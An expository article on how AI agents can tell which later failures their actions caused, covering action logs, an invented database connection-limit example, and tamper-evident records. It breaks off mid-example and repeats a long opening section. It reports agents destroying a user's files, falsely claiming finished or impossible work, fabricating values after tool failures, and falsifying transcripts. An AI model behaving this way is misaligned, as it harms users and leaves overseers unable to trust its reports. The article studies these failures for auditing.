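# How an AI agent can know which later events its own actions caused

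## What it takes to say that an agent caused a later event

Causal attribution for AI agents means working out which later events an agent's actions caused. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Agents run code, edit files, change settings and send messages. The effects often appear hours later and in other systems, mixed with the effects of other agents and of people. Engineers who investigate a failure from outside usually have time and access to many records, but an agent trying to tell whether it caused an event sees less of what happened.

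The law sometimes requires people to repair, report or warn about a danger they created. An agent can do this only if it can tell that the danger was its own doing. If it fails to recognize this, the danger stays in place, and if it mistakes somebody else's change for its own, it may undo something that was done for a good reason.

### What the agent does and what it sees

A language model produces text, and some of it can be a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, edit a file, query a service or send a message. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, executes the request and returns the result. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the sequence for Claude models. An application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, with the inputs each one takes. The model replies with the name of a tool and a set of arguments. The application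 runs the operation, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. According to the documentation, "The model never runs anything on its own." For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the application receives an account of what ran and what came back.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a model together with its harness. It also points out that the harness may reject or repair a proposed action before executing it. A tool call in the model's output therefore shows only what the model requested. Finding out what happened requires the harness's record of the execution and, often, the state of the system that the call was supposed to change.

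According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a model without a tool interface neither perceives its environment nor changes it. A model with one still receives only a selection of what happens there. In the scheme of Guo and colleagues, one part of the harness turns raw signals, such as terminal output and logs, into a form the model can use, and another part decides which of these enter the context, the text the model works from at each step.

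The result an agent gets from a tool can contain very little information. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of a hosted agent service, describes an interface in which every tool call consists of a name and an input, and returns a string. If the container that runs the agent's code dies, the model receives only an error message as the tool's result. In an earlier version of the service, Anthropic's engineers could not tell from the event stream whether a session had stopped because of a bug in the harness, a lost network packet or a dead container.

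*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists poor visibility into tools among the conditions that lead to incidents. An agent may not see all the logs of code it ran, and a coding agent may leave a bug in place because it never saw some of the error messages. The paper also cites an agent with remote access to a user's machine whose unintended changes left the computer unusable. The owner can see that the computer is broken, but an agent that reaches it only through remote commands may see only a failed call, which a network fault could equally have caused.

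An agent's view is also limited in time, because it receives no further results after its last tool call, even if its changes keep having effects.

### The connection-limit example

In an invented example, a database accepts a limited number of connections at once. A connection is an open channel through which a program sends queries. When all the connections are in use, the database refuses new ones. Three actions, labelled E, D and J, precede a failure.

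| Time | What happens | Connections wanted | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | E: an agent lowers the database's connection limit from 100 to 40 | 25 | 40 |
| 14:10 | The agent's session ends | 25 | 40 |
| 17:30 | D: a person deploys a service version that uses 35 connections instead of 25 | 35 | 40 |
| 02:00 | J: a second agent's nightly job opens 10 more | 45 | 40 |
| 02:07 | Orders fail | 45 | 40 |

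Nothing went wrong while the first agent was running. If it had checked the database at 14:10, it would have found 25 connections, under the limit of 40. The nightly job's 10 connections would have raised the total to only 35. The failure came 12 hours and 5 minutes after the limit change, and the agent was running for the first 8 minutes of that time.

### Who acted, and what followed

The question "Did I do this?" has two parts. Actor attribution establishes who performed an action, such as who lowered the limit at 14:02. Effect attribution establishes which later events depended on that action, for example whether the orders failed because of the lower limit.

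Evidence that an agent took an action does little to show that the action caused a later event, and vice versa. The harness's log may show beyond reasonable doubt that the first agent issued the call with the value 40 and that the database accepted it, but that doesn't explain why the orders failed. An engineer might raise the limit back to 100, watch the orders go through and conclude that the low limit mattered, without knowing who had set it, because several agents and people share one database account. Before an agent can say that it caused the failure, it needs evidence both that it set the limit and that the low limit made the orders fail.

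Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing agent runs, that holding a particular agent or step responsible for an outcome means making a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A log can show that a sub-agent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have differed without it.

Effect attribution also does not require a single cause. Ezell and colleagues, who borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, treat an incident as the product of a chain of causes. The failed orders have at least three causes, so the agent can have caused them even if the person who deployed the new version did too.

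Whether an agent is to blame for an event is a separate question from whether it caused the event. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes responsibility depend on both causal contribution and what a party could reasonably have foreseen. At 14:02 the first agent may have had no way to know that a service would need ten more connections by the evening. That could excuse the agent, but the limit would still be too low in the morning, and somebody would have to raise it.

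### After, connected, dependent

People can mean different things when they say "the limit change broke the orders." They may mean that the orders failed after the change, that a recorded path connects the change to the failure, or that the orders would not have failed without the change.

Timestamps are enough to show that an event came **after** an action, provided that the clocks agree. The failure came after the limit change, the deployment, the nightly job and everything else that anyone did that day. An investigator who picks the most recent change will pick the nightly job, which started seven minutes before the failure, and overlook the limit change from the previous afternoon. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave time order out of their list of relations. They record each step's time but don't link two steps merely because one follows the other. Time order can still rule out causes,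 since an action cannot have caused something that happened before it.

An action is **connected** to a later event when a chain of records leads from one to the other. For example, the agent's tool call wrote the value 40 into the database's configuration. The database read the configuration and later refused a connection, so the service returned an error for an order. Wang and colleagues use the relations "use" and "generate" for such links, and the harness can log them as they occur. Requiring such a chain rules out the many changes that never touched the database.

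A path from an action to a later event also doesn't prove that the action caused the event. The same path runs from the limit change to every order that succeeded between 14:02 and 02:07, because the database admitted those connections under the limit of 40 too, and those orders would also have succeeded with a limit of 100. A missing path is likewise only weak evidence that the action didn't cause the event. The survey's graphs describe a single agent run, and the failed orders lie outside the run that changed the limit, so any path to them has to continue through records that other systems keep. If the database doesn't record who changed its settings, the path breaks there, even though the change still makes the orders fail.

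An event **depends** on an action if it would not have happened without the action. The failure depended on the limit change, because all 45 connections would have fitted with the limit at 100. It also depended on the deployment and on the nightly job, because removing either one leaves 35 connections, which fit within the limit of 40.

No log records what would have happened that night if the limit had stayed at 100, because the limit changed. Wang and colleagues therefore hold that an investigator always infers dependence, by replaying a run, removing a step, injecting a fault or tracking how information flowed. They say a log can establish one closely related link, which is that an event triggered a step. When the harness itself starts a step in response to an event, this link holds by construction, and the harness can record it directly. Hu and colleagues measure a party's contribution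 by how much its decisions raised the probability of the harm. They describe this quantity as a theoretical anchor that is estimated, not observed.

The inference in the example is a subtraction that hardly anyone would dispute. But real services constantly open and close connections, and retry when the database refuses them, so the number of connections at the moment of failure may be uncertain. Still, an agent asking whether it caused an event needs to know whether the event depended on its action. Timing and recorded paths help by shortening the list of actions worth testing.

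### What counts as the agent's own action

Even when it is settled that a later event depended on an action, the word "I" is still ambiguous. Suppose everyone agrees that the failed orders would have gone through without the limit change. At 09:00 the next morning, the operator, the company that runs the agents, opens a new session on the same model, gives it the first agent's task, and asks whether it caused the failures.

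| What "own" covers | Answer of the 09:00 session |
|---|---|
| This run | No: the run began nearly seven hours after the failure |
| This run and its sub-agents | No: it has started none that touched the database |
| Earlier sessions with the same task | Yes, through the limit change (E) |
| All copies of the same model | Yes, through E, and through the nightly job (J) if the second agent runs on that model |
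| Everything the operator deploys | Yes, through E and J, and through the deployment (D) if the operator also runs the service |

Each of these boundaries has a practical difficulty of its own.

A single run seems the safest unit, though it can span more than one running program. In Anthropic's hosted service, the session log sits outside the harness, so when a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. It makes sense to count that as the same run, because the log links the work before and after the crash.

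A main agent can start sub-agents to do parts of its task, but it doesn't see the steps they take. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, each sub-agent begins with a fresh conversation. Its tool calls and their results stay there, and the main agent receives only the final message. If a sub-agent had lowered the limit and reported "database configuration tidied", the main agent would have delegated the change without seeing the number 40. It could truthfully say that it had issued no such command, but that answer would mislead anyone trying to find the fault.

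Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session with a fresh context, even when it is continuing an earlier task. It carries over only a file of standing instructions and the notes it wrote for itself. Unless it left a note about the limit in the 14:02 session, or can read the old log in the morning session, it won't know whether it changed the limit. It can accurately say "I have no record of changing it", but "I did not change it" would claim more than it can know.

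Copies of a model share their trained parameters, but each has its own history. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* points out that chatbot instances serving different users at the same time have no access to one another's memories.

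## What it takes to say that an agent caused a later event

Causal attribution for AI agents is the task of working out which later events an agent's actions caused. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Agents run code, edit files, change settings and send messages. The effects often appear hours later and in other systems, mixed with the effects of other agents and of people. Engineers who investigate a failure from outside usually have time and access to many records. An agent has a narrower view when it tries to work out whether it caused an event.

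The law sometimes requires people to repair, report or warn about a danger they created. An agent can do the same only if it can tell which dangers it created. It may leave a danger in place because it doesn't recognize the danger as its own, or undo a change that somebody else made for a good reason because it wrongly believes it made the change itself.

### What the agent does and what it sees

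Some of the text a language model produces can be a tool call, a structured request to run a command, edit a file, query a service or send a message. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, executes the request and returns the result. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the sequence for Claude models. An application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools with their inputs. To use a tool, the model replies with its name and a set of arguments. The application runs the operation, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. The documentation states that "the model never runs anything on its own." For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation and send the application an account of what ran and what came back.

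In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model together with its harness. They also point out that the harness may reject or repair a proposed action before executing it. A tool call in the model's output therefore shows only what the model requested. Finding out what happened requires the harness's record of the execution and, often, a check of the system the call targeted.

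According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a model can neither perceive nor change its environment without a tool interface. Even with one, it receives only some of the information about that environment. In Guo and colleagues' scheme, one part of the harness turns raw signals, such as terminal output and logs, into a form the model can use, and another part decides which of these enter the context, the text the model works from at each step.

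The result of a tool call can tell an agent very little about what happened. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted agent service in which every tool call consists of a name and an input, and returns a string. If the container that runs the agent's code dies, the model receives an error in the same way. In an earlier version of the service, Anthropic's engineers could not tell from the event stream whether a bug in the harness, a lost network packet or a dead container had caused a failure.

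*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) counts poor visibility into tools among the conditions that lead to incidents. An agent may not see all the logs of code it ran, and a coding agent may leave a bug unfixed because it never saw some of the error messages. The paper also cites an agent with remote access to a user's machine whose unintended changes left the computer unusable. The owner can see that the computer is broken, but an agent that reaches it only through remote commands may see only a failed call, which could equally mean a network fault.

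An agent's view is also limited in time. It receives no further results after its last tool call returns, even if its changes continue to have effects.

### The connection-limit example

In an invented example, a database accepts a limited number of connections at once. A connection is an open channel through which a program sends its queries. When all the connections are in use, the database refuses the next one. Three actions, labeled E, D and J, precede a failure.

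| Time | What happens | Connections wanted | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | E: an agent lowers the database's connection limit from 100 to 40 | 25 | 40 |
| 14:10 | The agent's session ends | 25 | 40 |
| 17:30 | D: a person deploys a service version that uses 35 connections instead of 25 | 35 | 40 |
| 02:00 | J: a second agent's nightly job opens 10 more | 45 | 40 |
| 02:07 | Orders fail | 45 | 40 |

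Nothing went wrong while the first agent was running. If it had checked the database at 14:10, it would have found 25 connections under a limit of 40. The nightly job's 10 connections would have brought the total to 35, still within the limit. The failure came twelve hours and five minutes after the limit change, and the agent was running for the first eight minutes of that time.

### Who acted, and what followed

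The question "Did I do this?" combines two questions. Actor attribution establishes who performed an action, for example who lowered the limit at 14:02. Effect attribution establishes which later events depended on that action, for example whether the orders failed because of the lower limit.

Evidence that an agent took an action is little help in showing that the action caused a later event, and vice versa. The harness's log may show beyond reasonable doubt that the first agent issued the call with the value 40 and that the database accepted it, without explaining why the orders failed. An engineer might raise the limit back to 100, watch the orders go through and conclude that the low limit mattered, but have no idea who had set it, because several agents and people share one database account. An agent needs both kinds of evidence before it can say that it caused the failure.

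*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on how to trace agent runs, makes a similar distinction. It treats holding a particular agent or step answerable for an outcome as a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A log can show that a sub-agent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have differed without that message.

Effect attribution also doesn't require a single cause. Ezell and colleagues, who borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, treat an incident as the product of a chain of causes. The failed orders have at least three causes, and the agent can be one of them even if the person who deployed the new version is another.

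Blame is a separate question from causation. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes responsibility depend on both causal contribution and what a party could reasonably have foreseen. At 14:02 the first agent may have had no way to know that a service would need ten more connections by the evening. That could excuse the agent, but the limit would still be too low in the morning, and somebody would have to raise it.

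### After, connected, dependent

Someone who says "the limit change broke the orders" may mean that the orders failed after the change, that a recorded path connects the change to the failure, or that the orders would not have failed without the change.

If the clocks agree, timestamps show that the failure came after the change. But it also came after the deployment, the nightly job and everything else anyone did that day. An investigator who picks the most recent change will pick the nightly job, which started seven minutes before the failure, and overlook a limit change from the previous afternoon. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave time order out of their list of relations. They record when each step happened, but do not link two steps merely because one followed the other. Time order can still rule out causes, since an action cannot have caused something that happened before it.

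Recording a path from the action to the later event takes more work. The agent's tool call wrote the value 40 into the database's configuration. The database read the configuration and later refused a connection, so the service returned an error for an order. Wang and colleagues describe such links with the relations "use" and "generate", and the harness can log them as they occur. The path excludes the many changes that never touched the database.

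A path from the limit change to an order does not prove that the change determined the order's outcome. The same path runs to every order that succeeded between 14:02 and 02:07, because the database admitted those connections under the limit of 40 as well. Those orders would also have succeeded with a limit of 100. A missing path is only weak evidence that the change did not cause a failure. The survey's graphs each describe a single agent run, and the failed orders lie outside the run that changed the limit, so any path to them has to continue through other systems' records. If the database does not record who changed its settings, the path breaks there, even if the change caused the failures.

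An event depends on an action if it would not have happened without that action. With the limit at 100, all 45 connections would have fitted, so the failure depended on the limit change. It also depended on the deployment and on the nightly job, since removing either one would have left 35 connections, which is under the limit of 40.

No log can show what would have happened that night if the limit had stayed at 100. Wang and colleagues therefore treat dependence as something an investigator always infers, by replaying a run, removing a step, injecting a fault or tracking how information flowed. They identify one related link that a log can establish. When the harness itself starts a step in response to an event, the event triggered the step by construction, and the harness can record the link directly. Hu and colleagues measure a party's contribution by how much its decisions raised the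 probability of the harm. They call this quantity a theoretical anchor, which one can estimate but not observe.

In the example, the inference is a subtraction that hardly anyone would dispute. But real services open and close connections all the time and retry when the database refuses them, so the count at the moment of failure may be uncertain. Still, to say that it caused a later event, an agent needs to show that the event depended on its action. Timing and recorded paths help by shortening the list of actions worth testing.

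### What counts as the agent's own action

Even when we know that an event depended on an action, it can be unclear what "I" refers to when an agent says "I caused it." Suppose everyone agrees that the orders would have gone through without the limit change. At 09:00 the next morning, the operator (the company that runs the agents) opens a new session on the same model, gives it the first agent's task, and asks whether it caused the failed orders.

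| What "own" covers | Answer of the 09:00 session |
|---|---|
| This run | No: the run began nearly seven hours after the failure |
| This run and its sub-agents | No: it has started none that touched the database |
| Earlier sessions with the same task | Yes, through the limit change (E) |
| All copies of the same model | Yes, through E, and through the nightly job (J) if the second agent runs on that model |
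| Everything the operator deploys | Yes, through E and J, and through the deployment (D) if the operator also runs the service |

A single run looks like the safest unit, but one run can span more than one running program. In Anthropic's hosted service, the session log sits outside the harness, so when a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. It makes sense to count this as the same run because the new harness continues from the same log.

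A main agent can start sub-agents for parts of its task, but it doesn't see them work. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, each sub-agent begins with a fresh conversation. Its tool calls and their results stay in that conversation, and the parent receives only the final message. If a sub-agent had lowered the limit and reported "database configuration tidied", the parent would have delegated the change without seeing the number 40. It could truthfully say that it had issued no such command, but that answer would mislead anyone trying to find the fault.

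A later session that continues a task doesn't remember the earlier work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session with a fresh context and carries over only a file of standing instructions and the notes it wrote for itself. Unless the 14:02 session left a note about the limit, or the morning session can read the old log, the morning session won't know whether the agent changed the limit. It could accurately say "I have no record of changing it," but not "I did not change it."

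Copies of a model share their trained parameters but not their histories. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) notes that chatbot instances serving different users at the same time cannot access one another's memories. If the second agent runs on the same model as the first, that fact gives neither any information about the other's changes.

A model's own use of "I" does not settle the agent's boundary. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) distinguishes five things "I" could refer to: the parameters, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Hao and Ho told five open-weight models that another deployment had the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was the model itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. The share rose to 70% after fine-tuning on short dialogues that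 identified the model with its parameters, 80% with its goal and 83% with its preferences. Models fine-tuned to identify with the running instance never answered yes. The experiment tested identity, not responsibility for an action, so it bears only indirectly on whether a model can tell "did I do this?" But it suggests that if an operator lets the model decide the boundary, the answer will depend on how the model was trained.

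The right boundary depends on what the answer is for. An agent that has to correct the limit should count everything done under the task it inherited. Someone checking whether a model habitually lowers limits without checking later demand has to look at all the model's copies. A customer with a lost order cares about what the company did, and Hu and colleagues cover this case by assigning each technical component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it. For the engineer at 09:00, "the company did it" is true but useless, because it leaves three changes to examine. A more useful reply is specific about its scope: "This session did not change the limit. An earlier session with the same task did, at 14:02."

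## Recording what the agent did

An agent needs an action log to find out whether it lowered the connection limit at 14:02. An action log is a time-ordered record of the agent's tool calls, with their arguments and results. How well the agent can determine what it did from the log depends on what each entry contains, who writes it and who could have altered it since.

### An entry for the 14:02 change

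A useful entry for the limit change could look like this. The command, written for the MySQL database system, changes the limit immediately and keeps the new value after a restart.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 0417 |
| Time | Started 14:02:11 UTC, finished 14:02:12 UTC |
| Run and agent | Run R-318, main agent, model and harness versions |
| Tool | `run_sql`, version 2.3, on the orders database |
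| Exact arguments | `SET PERSIST max_connections = 40` |
| Credentials | Database account `ops_shared`, supplied by the operator |
| Result | Success, no error |
| State before | `max_connections` = 100, read at 14:02:10 |
| State after | `max_connections` = 40, read at 14:02:13 |

**Time.** A slow command may take effect at any point between its start and its end, so the entry records both times. The clock used must also agree with other systems' clocks. The nightly job began at 02:00, and the orders failed at 02:07. If the order service's clock ran ten minutes slow, its log would show the failure at 01:57, before the job that helped to cause it.

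Each entry should identify the agent and include a run identifier, because several agents and people use the account `ops_shared` and the database's own log doesn't distinguish between them. A sub-agent's entry should also identify the run that started the sub-agent. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common format for such records. It is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has no official standing yet. Its sample record of an action includes the agent, the user it acted for, the chain of delegation between them, the permissions in force, and a trace identifier that links records of the same request across different systems.

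**Tool and exact arguments.** The same sample gives the service and the operation but has no field for the arguments, the result, or the state before and after. An entry with only "change setting" would not show whether the agent raised or lowered a limit. Because the harness may repair a call before running it, the log should keep both the requested call and the executed one. Secrets and personal data are an exception. Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend referring to a tool's output by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, so the log need not contain the output itself.

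The log entry names the account the agent used but never includes the password. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers also record how the agent got access, for example through the user's credentials, the developer's credentials, or an account it created itself.

The **result** of an action can be recorded as "success", "failure" or "unknown". If the network drops after the harness has sent the command, the database may or may not have carried it out, so the result is "unknown" until somebody reads the setting.

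Ezell and colleagues list a tool's state before, during and after the interaction among the things to retain. If an agent lowers a limit from 100 to 40, an engineer needs the old value to undo the change. The old value also matters for attribution. If the limit had already been 40, the command would have succeeded without changing anything, and it would hardly be worth investigating as a cause of later events.

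The harness should write the first part of the entry before it runs the command and add the result afterwards. Otherwise a crash in between could leave the database changed with no record of the command.

### Who writes the record

Wang and colleagues sort records by how they are made. Software writes an *instrumented* record as the event happens. A person or a model makes an *inferred* record by judging the evidence afterwards. A *declared* record is the agent's own assertion. In the example, entry 0417 is instrumented. An engineer's conclusion the next morning that the low limit made the orders fail is inferred. If the agent ended its session with the message "I reduced the connection limit and the order service is unaffected", that message is declared.

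Wang and colleagues consider declared records the weakest of these. They count an agent's stated reasoning as a declared record because the model produced that text and nobody observed the computation behind the action. A single log can therefore contain both stronger and weaker records. For example, some harnesses let the model attach a short description to each tool call. If the harness copies "tidy up database configuration" into the log, it has accurately recorded what the model wrote, but the description is still only the model's assertion.

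Instrumented records can also be wrong, because the harness records "success" whenever the tool reports it, even if that report is wrong. This is a good reason to read the setting again after the change.

### When the agent's account is wrong

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, the agent tried to create a directory, the command failed, and the agent carried on as if the directory existed. It then tried to move Gupta's files into it one by one. According to a blog post that Slashdot cites, because the directory didn't exist, each move renamed a file to the directory's name and overwrote the file moved before it, so only the last file survived.

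When the agent could not find the files, it told Gupta that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". This confession was another declared record, and the word "likely" marks it as a guess. Listing the directory after the first command would have shown that the folder wasn't there while all the files still existed. The public evidence is thin because it rests on Gupta's own account, which he posted on GitHub and which is no longer there, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*. The same article describes an agent from the software company Replit that told its user it could not roll back a database, but the rollback worked when the user tried it.

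Researchers can reproduce the failure in the Gemini case. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) measured what agents do when a tool doesn't return the value they need. In 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, the agents asserted a value anyway or invented a reason for withholding one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the call as failed. Agents that received an explicit failure signal reported it honestly. So a clear error in the result field helps the agent during the run as well as the investigator afterwards.

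An agent can also act on an unsupported belief. In one test run from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent making a travel booking described a reservation page without having captured it. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers and the status "confirmed". In another run, an agent wrote in an email that it had attached a handbook, but its tool call contained no attachment. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "execution hallucination" for cases where an agent claims to have completed steps it never performed.

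Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overstate what they did on long but feasible tasks. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as a code repository or a set of mathematical proofs, and compared each final report with the record of tool calls. A file counted as covered if any tool's output included a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The evidence contradicting the false claims was in the agents' contexts when they wrote their reports.

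Smyth and colleagues warn against extending these rates to all agent work. They designed their scenarios to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They suggest that training may cause the behavior by rewarding the appearance of a finished task. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models in the study still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

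In real use, false reports are a common kind of agent failure. Smyth and colleagues cite *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyzed 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where agent and developer were at odds. The percentage is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions.

A second model that reviews the agent's report is a weak safeguard if it relies on the agent's tone. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the state of the systems they worked on. Agents used confident language whether or not their actions had succeeded, and model judges treated that confidence as evidence of success. In tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the rate of false success was 44–52% where only the agent controlled the system and 3% where an independent process could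 verify its actions. The two kinds of task may differ in other ways, so verification may not explain the whole gap. The comparison still gives some support for reading the database setting before accepting the agent's report.

### How the agent loses its own record

The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested still had access to the evidence, but an agent that has to explain a failure the next morning usually has less of it.

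The agent may have lost some of the evidence during the session. A model can work from only a limited amount of text at a time, so in a long session many harnesses use compaction, in which the model writes a summary to replace the older part of the conversation. If the summary reads "adjusted database settings", the values 100 and 40 are gone from the agent's context. From then on, the agent has only a declared record of its early actions, even if the harness still keeps the original entry. The rest of the context is lost when the session ends.

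Delegation also removes evidence, because the main agent receives only a sub-agent's final message. Smyth and colleagues tested this in a further 1,200 runs, requiring sub-agents in some and prohibiting them in others. With sub-agents, more reviews covered every file. But when a review with sub-agents was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose the gap in 83–100% of runs, depending on the model. Misleading reports were more common with delegation for the Claude models, while the rate for the GPT models was near 100% either way. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them.

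If the harness stores a log outside the context, a later session can recover information lost through compaction or when a session ended, provided it has permission to read the log and some reason to look. At 09:00, a useful search would cover all changes that any run or its sub-agents made to the orders database over the past day, because a search of only the morning session's own entries would find nothing.

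The operator also needs to have kept the log. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers could arrange for no storage. They recommended longer storage where incidents are more likely or more severe. Thirty days would easily cover the failed orders, but if a low limit caused trouble only during the busiest week of the year, the record of who set it could already have been deleted.

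A handover note is shorter and easier to find. For the 14:02 session, it could read:

> At 14:02 UTC, the agent lowered `max_connections` on the orders database from 100 to 40 (log entry 0417). The database had 25 connections in use at the time. Running `SET PERSIST max_connections = 100` undoes the change.

With this note, the agent would know in the morning session what it had changed and how to reverse it. From the figure of 25 connections, it could also tell that it had chosen the limit for a level of demand that no longer held. The note is a declared record because the agent wrote it, but a reader can use the entry number to check it against the log. Better still, the harness could compile the list of changed settings from its own entries, and the agent could add its reasons.

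### What happens outside the tool calls

Even a complete log of tool calls leaves out much of what an agent causes. One command can start many programs, which start others, called child processes. For example, when an agent installs a software package, the package manager may run the package's install scripts. The log then contains the install command and its output, but may not show which files the scripts changed.

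Background jobs also separate an action from its effects in time. A command can start a program and return immediately while the program keeps running. An agent can also add a job to cron, the standard scheduler on Linux. If the first agent had scheduled a job at 14:05 to run at 02:00, its log would show the new line in the schedule at 14:05 and nothing at 02:00.

A missing log entry is poor evidence that the agent did nothing. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* lists a related mistake, in which someone judging a coding session concludes that the agent did not carry out a task even though its tool calls and file edits may have happened outside the chat log. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

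The operating system can record some of what the harness does not. A program has to make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start another program, open a file or connect to a network. Linux's built-in audit system logs the requests that match rules set by an administrator. Each record can include the time, the program, the process and its parent, the account and whether the request succeeded. The kernel also attaches the account originally used to log in. Child processes inherit this login identity and keep it even if they switch to another account.

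A newer method uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator run small programs in the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. *AgentSight* (Zheng et al., 2025) uses eBPF to capture the agent's traffic with the model and kernel events, such as new processes and opened files, and then matches the two. An investigator can then connect an install command that the model requested with the processes that followed, without changing the agent's code.

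The slowdown from recording varies widely. Zheng and colleagues report less than 3%. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) compared several general-purpose audit collectors and found that they slowed demanding workloads by a factor of two to eight and lost most events under sustained load. Part of the difference probably comes from the workloads, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. For attribution, lost events are worse than a slow machine, because an investigator may take a gap in the log as proof that nothing happened.

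Recording on the agent's own machine also misses changes made on other machines, however detailed the record is. The kernel there can log that a process connected to the orders database, but not that the setting changed, because that happened on the database server. Kuehlewind and Birkholz therefore want each service to write its own record at the point where the action took effect, based on the request it received rather than on what the agent reported. In the example, the database would log the command and the account `ops_shared`, and the harness's entry would show which run used the account.

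### Protecting the log

A log is less useful if the agent can change it. An agent might delete old log files without bad intent while freeing up disk space, but tampering also happens. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from the evaluation organization METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research reported on the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, always on a small scale.

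Wang and colleagues distinguish traces that a system merely logs from tamper-evident ones, in which later changes can be detected, and attested ones, which come with evidence of their origin. Anyone reading a trace that is merely logged has to trust whoever holds it. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed.

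The simplest protection is append-only storage, where new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed or deleted. It works only if the agent's credentials don't let the agent turn that restriction off.

A hash chain makes changes detectable. The logging software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's content and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If somebody changes the value in entry 0417 from 40 to 100, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Somebody who controls the whole log could recompute the hashes from 0417 onward, or delete the last entries, leaving a shorter chain that is still valid. To detect either, the operator has to keep a copy of a recent hash where that person cannot reach it.

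The writer of an entry can sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that content. If the agent can read the secret key, it can also sign false entries. Even a valid signature doesn't show that the recorded value is correct.

For these reasons Kuehlewind and Birkholz separate the recorder from the agent. In their view, an agent that records itself can produce useful data, but cannot by itself give an outsider a record that nobody can later disown. They allow the agent's host process to do the recording, because this is simpler to set up, but warn that the agent and recorder could then collude. To guard against that, they call for an independent recorder or for registering the entries with a transparency log, an append-only register that issues a receipt for each entry so that nobody can later deny that the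 entry existed or what it contained. Attestation adds evidence about the environment that produced the record, such as which software was running and how it was configured.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz name three problems their design does not solve. If a service refuses to record what happened at its boundary, there is no entry to protect. If the operators of all the roles collude, they can agree on a false entry. The design also does not address whether the model behind the agent is aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers and users intend.

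## Carrying an identifier from one system to the next

Even a well-protected action log covers only the agent's side. To follow the limit change into the order service, an investigator has to match the harness's entries with entries that other systems wrote. Sorting them all by time is unreliable because clocks on different machines disagree.

### Ordering events without clocks

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that does not depend on clocks. He treats each running program as a process, which is a sequence of events. Event a "happened before" event b, written a → b, in three cases:

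- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- Some event c lies between them, so that a → c and c → b.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other.

Suppose the connection-limit example involved only three messages:

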